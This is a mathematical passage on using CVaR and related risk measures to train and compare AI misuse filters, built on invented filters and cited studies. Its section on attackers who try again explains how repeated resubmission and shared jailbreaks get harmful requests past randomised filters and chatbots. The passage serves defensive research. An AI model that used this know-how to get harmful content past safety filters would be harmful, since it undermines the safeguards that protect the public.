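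The slope of the formula with respect to $t$ is $1 - P(L > t)/\alpha$, because raising $t$ increases the first term at rate 1 and reduces the excess of every loss above $t$, which is weighted by $1/\alpha$. The slope is negative while more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the losses are above $t$ and positive once fewer than $\alpha$ are. The minimum is therefore at the quantile where $P(L > t)$ first drops to $\alpha$ or below, which is VaR by definition.

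Now put $v = \text{VaR}_\alpha(L)$ into the formula, and write $p$ for $P(L > v)$, which is at most $\alpha$. The expected excess is the contribution of the losses above $v$ to the mean, minus $vp$. Rearranging gives

$$v + \frac{1}{\alpha}E\big[(L - v)_+\big] = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big( E\big[L \, \mathbf{1}_{L > v}\big] + (\alpha - p)\,v \Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{L>v}$ is 1 when the loss is above $v$ and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side takes every loss above $v$, adds just enough of the losses equal to $v$ to fill the tail, and averages. For filter A at 1%, $v$ is 1, $p$ is 0.59%, and the remaining 0.41% is the 41 pieces of everyday abuse from before.

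More than one value of $t$ can be best. At $\alpha = 0.1\%$, exactly 0.1% of A's losses are above $t$ for every $t$ from 20 up to 10,000, so the slope is zero over that range and every $t$ in it gives the same answer, 10,000.

Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, treat $t$ as money that a decision maker pays in advance towards an uncertain loss. Any part of the loss that the payment doesn't cover costs $1/\alpha$ times its face value. With $\alpha = 1\%$, each uncovered dollar costs a hundred dollars, and VaR is an amount worth setting aside. A filter's misses involve no such payment, but the analogy shows why the formula is convenient. Apart from the single extra number $t$, we only have to minimise an ordinary average over requests.

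### CVaR as the worst reweighting

A quite different formula gives the same number. Let the requests have losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ and probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \max_q \sum_{i=1}^n q_i \ell_i \quad \text{with } 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{\alpha} \text{ and } \sum_{i=1}^n q_i = 1.$$

CVaR is the largest average loss we can get by reassigning probabilities among requests, if no request's probability can be multiplied by more than $1/\alpha$. To reach this maximum, we give the request with the highest loss as much probability as the limit allows, then do the same for the next highest, and continue until the new probabilities add up to 1. The requests that receive probability originally had a combined probability of $\alpha$, so the maximum is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of requests.

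This form, called the dual, also gives a short proof that CVaR is coherent. For any fixed $q$, the reweighted average satisfies all four axioms, with equality for subadditivity. Taking the largest such average preserves monotonicity, translation and positive homogeneity. It also preserves subadditivity, because the $q$ that is worst for $L + L'$ is also allowed for $L$ and for $L'$. The average of $L$ under that $q$ is therefore at most the CVaR of $L$, and the same holds for $L'$, so the CVaR of $L + L'$ is at most the sum of the two CVaRs.

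The argument didn't depend on the limit $1/\alpha$, so any set of permitted reweightings gives a coherent measure. For a finite list of requests, every coherent measure arises this way. In their abstract, Artzner and colleagues call this the universality of scenario-based methods for providing coherent measures.

Distributionally robust optimisation means training against the worst reweighting of the data within a permitted set. Minimising CVaR fits that description exactly. If $\ell_i(f)$ is the loss of filter $f$ on the $i$-th of $n$ equally likely requests, the developer solves

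$$\min_f \; \max_q \; \sum_{i=1}^n q_i \, \ell_i(f) \quad \text{with } 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n} \text{ and } \sum_{i=1}^n q_i = 1.$$

Royset illustrates this with two people who always rank options the same way. One trusts the probabilities but dislikes large losses, and so compares options by CVaR. The other cares only about the average loss but suspects the probabilities are wrong by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$, and assumes the worst case.

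For a filter, the suspicious person has the better argument, because mass-casualty requests are 0.2% of the test set but could be a quite different share of real traffic. At $\alpha = 1\%$, each request can become up to 100 times as common. If all mass-casualty requests became 100 times as common, they would make up 20% of harmful traffic. Filter A would miss half of those requests, and its mean loss would be about 1,000, close to the CVaR of 1,010. At this $\alpha$, CVaR is therefore a reasonable approximation of the mean loss after a large shift in what people ask.

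At $\alpha = 0.1\%$, A's CVaR is 10,000, because the worst reweighting puts all the probability on the ten requests that A misses. If all the harmful traffic concerned mass-casualty weapons, A would still catch half of it, and its mean loss would be only 5,000. The worst reweighting corresponds to attackers who have found the wordings that get through and use nothing else. This is plausible, since people do share jailbreaks, but a developer worried only about the mix of topics would do better to reweight whole classes.

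### Filters A and B again

CVaR for the two filters at several tail fractions, with the original severities of 1, 20 and 10,000, is as follows.

| Tail fraction α | Requests in the tail | CVaR, filter A | CVaR, filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 10,000 | 10.1 | 15.1 |
| 5% | 500 | 202 | 302 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,010 | 1,510 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 5,010 | 7,505 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

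A 5% tail is large enough to include all of either filter's misses. CVaR is then the mean divided by $\alpha$, so it ranks the filters the same way the mean does. It can rank them differently only if the tail is smaller than at least one filter's share of missed requests.

A tail can also be too small. At 0.1% it contains ten requests, and filters A and B each miss at least ten from the mass-casualty class, so their CVaRs are equal. Cutting filter B's mass-casualty misses from 15 to 11 would not change its CVaR. At 0.2% the tail is as large as the whole class, so every miss in that class affects CVaR. For this example, that suggests choosing an $\alpha$ no smaller than the share of the class that matters most.

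A already has a lower mean than B here because the scale includes a severity of 10,000, so CVaR changes the size of the gap but not the ranking. On a short severity scale, the choice of $\alpha$ determines which filter is better. If the severities are 1, 3 and 5, B has the lower mean, 0.0372 against 0.0377, but A has the lower CVaR at 1%, 2.38 against 2.58. The ranking switches at a tail fraction of 2.34%. Using CVaR can therefore partly compensate for a scale that understates the worst harms, though correcting the scale would be simpler.

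More risk aversion isn't always better. A third invented filter, C, scored with the original severities, misses 9 mass-casualty requests, one fewer than A, and the same 180 pieces of everyday abuse. But it misses 600 of the 980 serious crimes, while A misses 49. C is slightly worse than A by the mean, at 10.2, but better by CVaR at 1%, at 918 against 1,010. The tail contains 100 requests, of which 9 are mass-casualty requests and 91 are serious crimes, so the other 509 missed crimes don't affect CVaR. C could miss all 980 serious crimes and every insult without raising its CVaR.

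Filter C has a lower CVaR than A when $\alpha$ is below 5.67%, and a higher one when $\alpha$ is above that. Most people would probably prefer A, because C lets through 61% of the requests for help with serious crime. But someone who expects real attackers to send far more mass-casualty requests than the test set contains could reasonably prefer C.

### Other coherent measures

One way to soften the sharp edge of the tail is to let the weights vary. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of all the losses in order of size, in which a worse loss never has a smaller weight:

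$$\rho(L) = \int_0^1 w(u)\, \text{VaR}_u(L)\,du,$$

where $w$ is non-negative, never increases as $u$ grows, and integrates to 1. CVaR is the special case with $w = 1/\alpha$ inside the tail and zero outside. Royset shows that every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different tail fractions. The simplest mixture is

$$(1 - \lambda)\,E[L] + \lambda\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L),$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Under this measure each of filter C's missed crimes adds something to the risk. It adds very little, though, because CVaR at 1% is so much larger than the mean. With a tail of 1%, A comes out ahead of C only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.0011.

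Royset describes a theorem of Kusuoka's about coherent measures that depend only on how often each loss occurs. Each of these measures is the largest value over some set of mixtures of CVaRs. So if one filter has a CVaR no higher than another's at every $\alpha$, that filter is at least as good under all these measures. With the original severities, this condition holds for A and B, so we can compare them without choosing among the measures, but it doesn't hold for A and C.

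Another option starts from the spread of the losses. The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation seems natural, but it fails monotonicity because unusually small losses also increase the standard deviation. An example of Royset's, moved up by two units, has one option that loses either 2 or 0 with equal chances and another that loses 2 whenever the first does and 1 otherwise. The first is never worse. Yet its mean plus twice its standard deviation is 3, against 2.5 for the second. The mean plus upper semideviation avoids this by counting only the losses above the mean:

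$$\rho(L) = E[L] + \lambda\sqrt{E\big[(L - E[L])_+^2\big]}.$$

This measure is coherent for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Royset's dual form multiplies each case's probability by at least $1 - \lambda$, so the new probabilities can't be negative when $\lambda$ is at most 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the measure gives 326 for filter A, 402 for B and 310 for C. An attraction is that users don't have to choose a tail fraction, but they have to choose $\lambda$ instead, which is harder to explain to a policy team than "the average of the worst 1%".

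### What the axioms leave open

The mean and the maximum both satisfy all four axioms. A developer who minimises average loss is therefore already using a coherent measure and would need some other reason to change. There is reason to avoid VaR and the mean plus standard deviation, because neither is coherent.

Blier-Wong and colleagues propose a further axiom that, together with several more familiar conditions, singles out CVaR. It concerns two institutions that toss a coin to decide which of two losses each must bear. They may agree beforehand on a payment that depends on the toss, and the axiom requires that such payments can remove the extra risk the toss creates. CVaR satisfies this axiom, while VaR and the average of two CVaRs at different tail fractions do not. Institutions that trade risks may find the axiom persuasive, but it has no obvious counterpart for a filter, and it still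 does not determine $\alpha$.

A sensible value of $\alpha$ depends on how rare the worst class is and how far its frequency might shift, and a developer has to estimate both. The 1% and 5% tails common in finance are also not much help, since in the example a 5% tail ranks A and B the same way the mean does.

The axioms also don't determine the severities. Filter A's CVaR at 1% is almost proportional to the severity assumed for a mass-casualty miss, and would fall to 110 if that severity were 1,000 instead of 10,000. If every miss had the same severity, CVaR would depend only on the false-negative rate.

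Gaps in the test data are harder to notice. The worst-case reweighting can make a rare request a hundred times as common, but it can't add a kind of request that the test set lacks. On a test set with no weapons requests, such as the 68 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a filter that misses every weapons request has the same CVaR, at any $\alpha$, as an otherwise identical filter that catches them all.

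## Does CVaR training help when each decision is only right or wrong?

If every miss counts the same and a filter always gives the same text the same decision, the filter with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR, whatever the tail fraction, so minimising CVaR can't do better than minimising the average. For CVaR to make a difference, a developer has to weight misses by severity, calculate CVaR over classes of harm instead of individual texts, train on a smooth loss, or randomise the filter's decisions.

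### Why the tail adds nothing

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, have a very short proof. Suppose a filter misses a share $e$ of $n$ harmful requests, with a loss of 1 for each miss and 0 for each catch. In its dual form, CVaR is the largest average loss that any reweighting of the requests can produce, if no request's weight exceeds $1/(\alpha n)$. Caught requests add nothing to this average, so it equals the total weight on the missed requests. There are $en$ of them, so their total weight is at most $en/(\alpha n) = e/\alpha$, and it can't exceed 1 either. Therefore

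$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left\{1, \frac{e}{\alpha}\right\}.$$

The right-hand side never falls as $e$ rises, so the filter with the smallest $e$ has the smallest CVaR. If at least one available filter has an error rate below $\alpha$, the filters that minimise CVaR are exactly those that minimise the error rate. If none does, they all have a CVaR of 1, so CVaR can't be used to choose between them.

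Filter A misses 2.39% of the harmful requests, so its CVaR under this loss is 0.478 at $\alpha = 5\%$ and 1 at $\alpha = 1\%$. Filter B's CVaR is 0.428 at 5% and 1 at 1%. These figures don't depend on which harms a filter misses, so B looks better at 5% even though it misses five more requests for help with mass killing. At 1%, both filters score the same as a filter that blocks nothing.

Computing CVaR over all traffic instead of only harmful requests doesn't help. Suppose that 3% of traffic is harmful and that only misses count as losses. CVaR at $\alpha = 3\%$ over all traffic then equals the false-negative rate. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) proves that, for any non-negative loss, if only a fraction $\alpha$ of cases can have a nonzero loss, CVaR at $\alpha$ is the ordinary average over those cases.

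Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had earlier proved a similar result. They limited the reweightings by f-divergence, a measure of how far the reweighted data are from the original, rather than by capping each weight. In practice, a developer who tunes a filter's settings by its worst-case zero-one loss will choose the settings with the lowest ordinary error rate.

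*Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) shows that most of the usual alternatives to CVaR fail in the same way. A zero-one loss has only two possible values, so the error rate determines its whole distribution. Any risk measure that depends only on that distribution, and never improves when losses get worse, must rank filters by error rate, apart from ties. VaR, the spectral measures and the mean plus upper semideviation all meet these conditions. Measures that resemble the variance can rank filters differently, but they don't help, because a filter that is always wrong has the same zero variance as one that is always right.

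### Adding severity, or grouping by class

With severities of 1, 20 and 10,000, the loss has more than two values and the proof no longer applies. But CVaR still ranks filters by mean severity whenever the tail is large enough to hold all their misses, as the 5% tail was for A and B. A lemma in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) covers the general case. The fewer harmful requests the filters miss, the smaller the tail must be for CVaR to rank them differently from mean severity. For filters that miss 0.5% of harmful requests, $\alpha$ must be below 0.5%. Above that, any difference from ranking by false-negative rate comes from the severities, which a developer could put into an ordinary average.

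Hu and colleagues group the data instead. Their theorem depends on the freedom to put weight on the missed items and none on the others, so they require all items in a group to have the same weight. To make the ten mass-casualty requests that filter A misses more common, the reweighting must then do the same for the ten it catches. For one kind of f-divergence and moderate shifts, the worst-case risk becomes

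$$R + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_c \pi_c (R_c - R)^2},$$

where $R$ is the overall error rate, $R_c$ is the error rate in class $c$, $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$ and $\delta$ is the size of the permitted shift. The second term is large when a filter does much worse on some classes than on others. At $\delta = 0.5$, the value Hu and colleagues use in their experiments, the formula gives 4.0% for filter A and 4.6% for filter B. A now comes out ahead even though every miss has the same severity, and it does so for any $\delta$ above about 0.05.

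Hu and colleagues tested grouped training with linear models on eight datasets, none of them about harmful content. The groups were labels in some tests and subcategories within a label in others. Compared with average-loss training, grouped training reduced the worst-case grouped error in 11 of 12 comparisons and raised the ordinary error in 11 of 12. On a letter-recognition dataset grouped by label, for instance, the worst-case error fell from 36.6% to 22.5% while the ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. So grouping does change which classifier is best. Label CVaR, which takes the tail over the class risks, relies on the same idea.

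### CVaR on cross-entropy

The equivalence holds for the zero-one loss, but developers train on a surrogate such as cross-entropy, which can take any positive value. Training with CVaR on cross-entropy can therefore produce a different filter from training on the average loss. With 10,000 harmful examples and $\alpha = 1\%$, only the 100 with the highest loss count toward the CVaR objective, while all of them count toward the average.

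The different filter may be worse. Holland has a toy example with two scoring rules and three kinds of data point. Suppose the outlying kind makes up 10% of the data and lies twice as far out as the others. Rule 1 gets the outliers wrong and everything else right, and rule 2 does the reverse:

| | Error rate | Mean logistic loss | CVaR of logistic loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 10% | 0.52 | 4.02 |
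| Rule 2 | 90% | 1.92 | 2.13 |

Logistic loss is cross-entropy for two labels. Rule 1 assigns very high probability to its wrong answers, so CVaR training at any tail fraction below about 19% selects rule 2, which is wrong nine times out of ten. Few real model families have options this poor, but the example rules out a general guarantee.

The same can happen in a filter with a threshold of 0.5. Suppose training raises the scores of the ten lowest-scored harmful texts from 0.001 to 0.1, and lowers the scores of 200 other harmful texts from 0.6 to 0.4. If those ten texts are the whole tail, CVaR falls from 6.9 to 2.3. But the filter still misses the ten, and now it also misses the other 200. The change isn't necessarily bad, because a developer could lower the threshold to catch them all, though this would cause more false alarms. But we can't conclude from the lower CVaR alone that the filter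 misses fewer harmful texts.

There are some positive results for surrogate losses, but most don't cover CVaR. Hu and colleagues prove that, with an unlimited family of models and perfect knowledge of the data, worst-case training on common surrogates can still yield the classifier with the lowest ordinary error. Their proof requires a smooth penalty on reweighting, whereas CVaR imposes a hard cap. Holland proves a similar theorem for a family of risk measures and explains why CVaR falls outside it. Losses below the tail have no effect on CVaR, and at a threshold of 0.5 a miss can have a cross-entropy as low as 0.69, so if the tail starts above that value, some misses don't affect CVaR at all.

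A very low CVaR limits misses. At a threshold of 0.5, each missed harmful example has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69. If the CVaR on the harmful examples is below 0.69, their false-negative rate is therefore at most $\alpha \times \text{CVaR}/0.69$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of examples in the tail. This is only an upper bound, so the filter with the lowest CVaR can still miss more harmful examples than another filter. Average-loss training has a related weakness when the model family is limited. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) recounts a result that minimising a convex surrogate can give an error rate near 100% even when the family contains a nearly perfect classifier.

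Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, argue for training on the average of the $k$ largest losses, which is CVaR with $\alpha = k/n$. They say this can reduce the penalty on examples the model already classifies correctly, leaving more capacity for the hard ones. But *Minimizing Close-k Aggregate Loss Improves Classification* (2018) presents small datasets on which this training makes far more mistakes than necessary, because it prioritizes examples far from the decision boundary over those near it.

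Hu and colleagues' experiments also support the sceptics. Worst-case training without groups had a higher ordinary error than average-loss training in all 12 comparisons, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point. Their theorem implies that it therefore did no better on worst-case zero-one loss, which it was meant to reduce. They attribute this to worst-case training behaving like average-loss training with a steeper loss, which makes it sensitive to outliers. They used a different reweighting set from CVaR's, but CVaR also concentrates on the largest losses and should have the same problem with mislabelled examples.

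### Networks that fit every training example

A large network can often classify its whole training set correctly, with a loss close to zero on every example. The mean, the CVaR and the worst class risk are then all close to zero, so training on any of them can improve little. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues demonstrated this for training on the worst group's average loss in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). One of their tasks was to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

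| Training on CelebA | Worst-group test accuracy, average loss | Worst-group test accuracy, worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Under standard settings, both networks had near-perfect training accuracy in every group and did equally badly on the worst group of new photographs. The parameter penalty and early stopping kept the networks from fitting every training example, so they had to fit some less well in order to fit others better, and the choice of objective then made a large difference. Average accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points. On a task with photographs of birds, however, worst-group training raised the worst group's test accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% even under standard settings.

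*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) offers a theoretical reason. Take a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained on squared error, where no example is a linear combination of the others. Each training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and only one set of parameters reachable this way fits every example. So if the training loss goes to zero, the model ends up with those parameters however the examples were weighted. The paper extends this result to very wide networks, assuming that each example's weight settles at a positive value. CVaR may violate that assumption because it gives zero weight to everything outside the tail. Still, a filter can easily memorise 20 training examples about mass-casualty weapons, and once it has, we can't tell from CVaR on the training set whether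 it will recognise a new one.

### Boosted CVaR Classification

The proof of the equivalence also assumes a deterministic filter. Zhai and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption by drawing one of several models at random for each decision. The loss on an item is then the probability of getting it wrong, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Zhai and colleagues give an example with five models, each 90% accurate, in which no two models are wrong on the same item. On half of all items, therefore, exactly one model is wrong. A classifier that picks one of the five at random gets each of these items wrong with probability 0.2. Its average error is still 10%, but its CVaR at 10% is 0.2, compared with 1 for any single model. They also prove that a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error.

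Their method, Boosted CVaR Classification, builds such a set of models. The cheaper of its two main versions works like this:

1. Give all training examples equal weight.
2. Train a model on examples drawn according to their weights, using ordinary cross-entropy.
3. Record which examples the model gets wrong, and set each example's weight in proportion to $\exp(\eta m)$, where $m$ is the number of models so far that got it wrong and $\eta$ is a step size.
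4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough models.
5. On validation data, solve a linear program for the probabilities of choosing each model that give the lowest CVaR.
6. For each new input, draw one model with these probabilities and use its decision.

A developer who changes $\alpha$ only has to repeat step 5. In the other version, a linear program also chooses the example weights, subject to the cap of $1/(\alpha n)$, so each $\alpha$ needs its own set of models. CVaR on the training data is guaranteed to be low if the learner in step 2 can always achieve a low weighted error and there are enough models. For 50,000 examples and a gap of 0.1 from the ideal, the guarantee requires at least 500 models.

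Zhai and colleagues used 50 or 100 models. They tested the method on COMPAS, a table of criminal records for predicting reoffending, on hair colour in CelebA, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They ran each experiment with five random seeds. At small tail fractions, the randomised classifier had a much lower test CVaR than a single model trained on average loss, on all four datasets. At large tail fractions, the two had about the same CVaR, because the linear program gave nearly all the probability to the first model, which was trained on average loss. On CIFAR-10, the version of the method that needs less computation matched the one that needs more. Training 30 models took three to six times as long as training one.

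Part of the gain comes from how CVaR is defined. A single model's CVaR is 1 at any tail fraction below its error rate, so almost any disagreement among the models in a mixture will give the mixture a lower CVaR. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the better tail performance comes from lower accuracy on most items. They compare the method with a single model and an equal-probability mixture, but not with a majority vote. In the five-model example, a majority vote would be right on every item, so its average error and CVaR would both be zero.

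The improvement also depends on averaging each item's loss over the random draw before taking the tail. If each combination of an item and a draw counts as a separate case instead, 10% of cases in the five-model example have a loss of 1, and CVaR at 10% is 1 again. In general, for any fixed $t$ in the formula $t + E[(L-t)_+]/\alpha$, the mixture's value is an average of the separate models' values, so its CVaR can't be lower than that of the best single model. *Dice-sion Making under Uncertainty* gives conditions on a risk measure under which deterministic decisions are always optimal, and this averaging property is enough to satisfy one of them. It also finds that randomising can help a decision maker who doesn't know the true probabilities and plans for the worst case. That fits the case of an attacker who has to choose a text before the draw and gets one try.

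### Attackers who try again

Misuse filters rarely face such an attacker. Zhai and colleagues warn that people could game a randomised model by using it repeatedly, like someone who resubmits a credit card application until it succeeds, and they leave the problem open. If a filter misses a text with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the text gets through at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

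$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 0.2$ and $k = 10$, this is 0.89. In the five-model example, half of the harmful texts have this weakness, so about 45% of all harmful texts would get through within ten attempts. Any one of the five models, used alone, would let through 10%, however often the attacker resubmitted the same text. The randomised filter would let through 18% by the second attempt.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They tested an image classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Even with 100 copies per vote, the classifier was less robust against a repeating attacker when it used fresh noise for each attempt than when it used the same noise every time. Wu, Chen and Liu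 (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, point out that even a classifier that is right 99% of the time on a given input will probably fail at least once within a few hundred attempts.

Chatbots already have this weakness, because they generate their answers at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful queries. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the share of queries with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% with a single answer per query to 74.0% with 10,000. A randomised filter would give attackers a second source of randomness to exploit. However, *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that attempts aren't always independent. If they tend to fail together, the formula overstates the attacker's chances.

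One good reason to randomise is that a deterministic filter has fixed blind spots, and an attacker who finds one can use it every time. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, model attack and defence as a game and prove that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one does better. Their randomised classifier was 55% accurate on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack, against 42% for a standard defence. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) also finds that the best defence in its game is to randomise over thresholds. Lucas and colleagues found that most of the robustness of randomised defences survives without the randomness, but one defence's accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% when they fixed its noise.

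The comparison depends mainly on what happens to an attacker after a failed attempt. If one blocked request got an attacker permanently banned, a miss probability of 0.2 would be far better for the defender than a reliable way through. But an attacker with ten accounts is back to a 0.89 chance of getting at least one request through, and few companies would ban someone over a single flag from a filter that also raises false alarms.

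A developer could try to keep the benefits of randomising while fixing the choice for each input. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019) study such approximations in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*. In their hashing method, as Wu and colleagues describe it, a fixed function of the input picks a threshold that looks random but is always the same for that input. Resubmitting an identical text then gives the same result, but changing a word may give it an unrelated threshold. Wu and colleagues propose a hash that usually treats similar inputs alike, which would make rewording less effective. With either hash, the filter is deterministic, so the equivalence applies again. If a hash permanently assigned each request to one of the five models in the example, the filter would miss about 10% of requests, and its CVaR at 10% would rise back to about 1.

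## How can each class of harm have its own measure of risk?

A developer can bring classes of harm into a measure of risk in three ways. The first is to apply a tail measure such as CVaR inside each class, so that the weapons requests a filter handles worst count for more than other weapons requests. The second is to average the loss within each class and apply the tail measure across those averages, so that the classes the filter handles worst count for more. The third is to do both. A tail measure inside each class can't make weapons count for more relative to insults, because fixed weights still determine how much each class counts. A tail measure across classes can, but it gives more weight to the classes with the highest average loss, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

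### A risk measure inside each class

Vitt, Dentcheva and Xiong (2018), in *Risk-Averse Classification*, give each class its own coherent measure of risk. They avoid the problem with zero-one losses by measuring how wrong each decision is. Every class has a region where the model's output ought to fall, and the error on an example is the distance from the output to that region. For a filter with score $m(x)$ and threshold $\tau$, the error is

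$$\max\{0,\ \tau - m(x)\} \text{ if } x \text{ is harmful}, \qquad \max\{0,\ m(x) - \tau\} \text{ if } x \text{ is harmless.}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a harmful text that scores 0.45 has an error of 0.05, one that scores 0.05 has an error of 0.45, and one that the filter catches has an error of zero.

Write $Z_c$ for the error on a random text of class $c$. The developer picks a coherent measure $\rho_c$ for each class, perhaps the mean for harmless texts and CVaR for weapons requests, and minimises

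$$\sum_c w_c\,\rho_c(Z_c), \qquad w_c \ge 0, \quad \sum_c w_c = 1.$$

A classifier is Pareto-optimal if every available classifier with a lower risk in one class has a higher risk in another. Vitt and colleagues prove that, for linear models, every Pareto-optimal classifier minimises some weighted sum of the class risks.

They also prove that such a classifier minimises an ordinary weighted average of the errors, with weights that nobody knows in advance. The proof uses the dual form, in which a coherent measure is the largest average over a set of reweightings. For the best classifier, the worst reweighting gives the $j$-th of the $n_c$ examples in class $c$ a multiplier $\zeta_{cj}$, and the multipliers average 1 within the class. The weight of that example is therefore

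$$\mu_{cj} = \frac{w_c\,\zeta_{cj}}{n_c}.$$

If $\rho_c$ is CVaR with a tail of 25% and the class has 20 examples, the five examples with the largest errors share the whole weight $w_c$ and the other 15 get none. The total is $w_c$ for any tail fraction, so a developer who sets $w_c$ too low for weapons requests can't correct that by shrinking the tail.

The worst misses within a class may not deserve the extra weight. A request that scores 0.45 gets through just as one that scores 0.05 does, and that miss is probably easier to fix. The best reason to concentrate on very low scores is that they may come from a kind of request the filter hasn't learned to recognise at all, such as questions in a code that a group of attackers shares.

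### Three small datasets

Vitt and colleagues tested several combinations of measures on three public datasets, with linear classifiers and cross-validation. The combination with the highest F1 on all three used the mean plus a semideviation for the larger class and a mixture of the mean and CVaR for the smaller one. Here it is beside training on average error:

| Dataset (share of smaller class) | Training objective | Recall on smaller class | False-positive rate | F1 |
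|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (37.1%) | Average error | 0.929 | 5.9% | 0.916 |
| | Separate measures | 0.958 | 3.1% | 0.953 |
| Diabetes (34.8%) | Average error | 0.701 | 21.4% | 0.668 |
| | Separate measures | 0.769 | 25.0% | 0.688 |
| Seismic hazard in mines (6.6%) | Average error | 0.624 | 19.5% | 0.284 |
| | Separate measures | 0.488 | 9.5% | 0.344 |

On the breast cancer data, the separate measures reduced both misses and false alarms. On the seismic data, which are the closest of the three datasets to a misuse problem, F1 rose because false alarms halved, but misses rose from 64 to 87 of the 170 hazardous cases. At its default threshold, the classifier trained with separate measures is therefore worse for someone worried about the rare class. AUROC was about the same (0.755 with separate measures and 0.762 with average error), so most of the difference seems to come from accepting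 more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, which a developer could also do by moving the threshold.

The comparison also favours the new method because Vitt and colleagues tuned its class weights and tail fractions for the score they report, while the average-error model had no such settings.

The experiments also provide little evidence about tails. The tail fractions used for the table's results were 0.75, 0.56 and 0.84, so CVaR covered more than half of the smaller class each time. Vitt and colleagues also report CVaR on the held-out data, at tail fractions from 0.75 to 0.95, but every figure equals the mean error divided by $\alpha$, so the tail included every error. On the seismic data, the average-error model had the lowest mean error on the rare class, 0.064, compared with 0.089 to 0.132 for the risk-averse models.

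### A tail across classes

*Class-Weighted Classification* (Xu, Dan and colleagues, 2020) studies a measure of risk across classes, motivated by the difficulty of choosing class weights. With two labels, giving a class more weight amounts to moving the threshold. If misses count nine times as much as false alarms, for example, the best threshold on the true probability of harm falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A classifier built for one pair of weights and judged by another makes the wrong choice on every text whose probability of harm lies between the two thresholds, and more training data won't help. Xu and colleagues therefore minimise the worst weighted risk over a set of possible weights.

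One such set leads to label CVaR. Pick a harmful request at random and, instead of its own loss, write down the class risk $R_c$ of the class it belongs to. If the class risk is the false-negative rate, then for filter A this number is 0.02 with probability 90%, 0.05 with probability 9.8%, and 0.5 with probability 0.2%. Label CVaR is the CVaR of that number. With $\pi_c$ for the share of class $c$, its dual form is

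$$\text{LCVaR}_\alpha = \max_q \sum_c q_c\,\pi_c R_c \quad \text{with } 0 \le q_c \le \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ and } \sum_c q_c\,\pi_c = 1,$$

and the same argument as for ordinary CVaR turns it into a minimum over a single extra number:

$$\text{LCVaR}_\alpha = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_c \pi_c\,(R_c - t)_+ \right\}.$$

To calculate it, we fill the tail with whole classes, starting from the one with the highest risk. At $\alpha = 0.1$, filter A's tail has room for all of the mass-casualty class and all of the serious-crime class:

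$$\frac{0.002 \times 0.5 + 0.098 \times 0.05}{0.1} = 0.059.$$

At $\alpha = 0.01$ only 0.008 of the serious-crime share fits, and the result is 0.14. At $\alpha = 0.002$ only the mass-casualty class is left, with its risk of 0.5. For the three invented filters:

| Tail fraction α | Largest possible weight on mass-casualty class | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.079 |
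| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.059 | 0.064 | 0.609 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.612 |
| 0.002 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.612 |

Label CVaR ranks A ahead of B at any $\alpha$ below 0.25, even though every miss counts the same. CVaR over single requests could never do this with a zero-one loss, but label CVaR reweights whole classes, as Hu and colleagues' grouped training does. Filter C, which misses 61% of serious crimes, looked better than A under CVaR with severities but is clearly worse than A under label CVaR.

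The second column of the table shows a limitation. A class's share can grow by at most a factor of $1/\alpha$, so its weight can't exceed $\pi_c/\alpha$. A rare class therefore dominates only when $\alpha$ is as small as the class's frequency. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the mass-casualty class has at most 2% of the weight.

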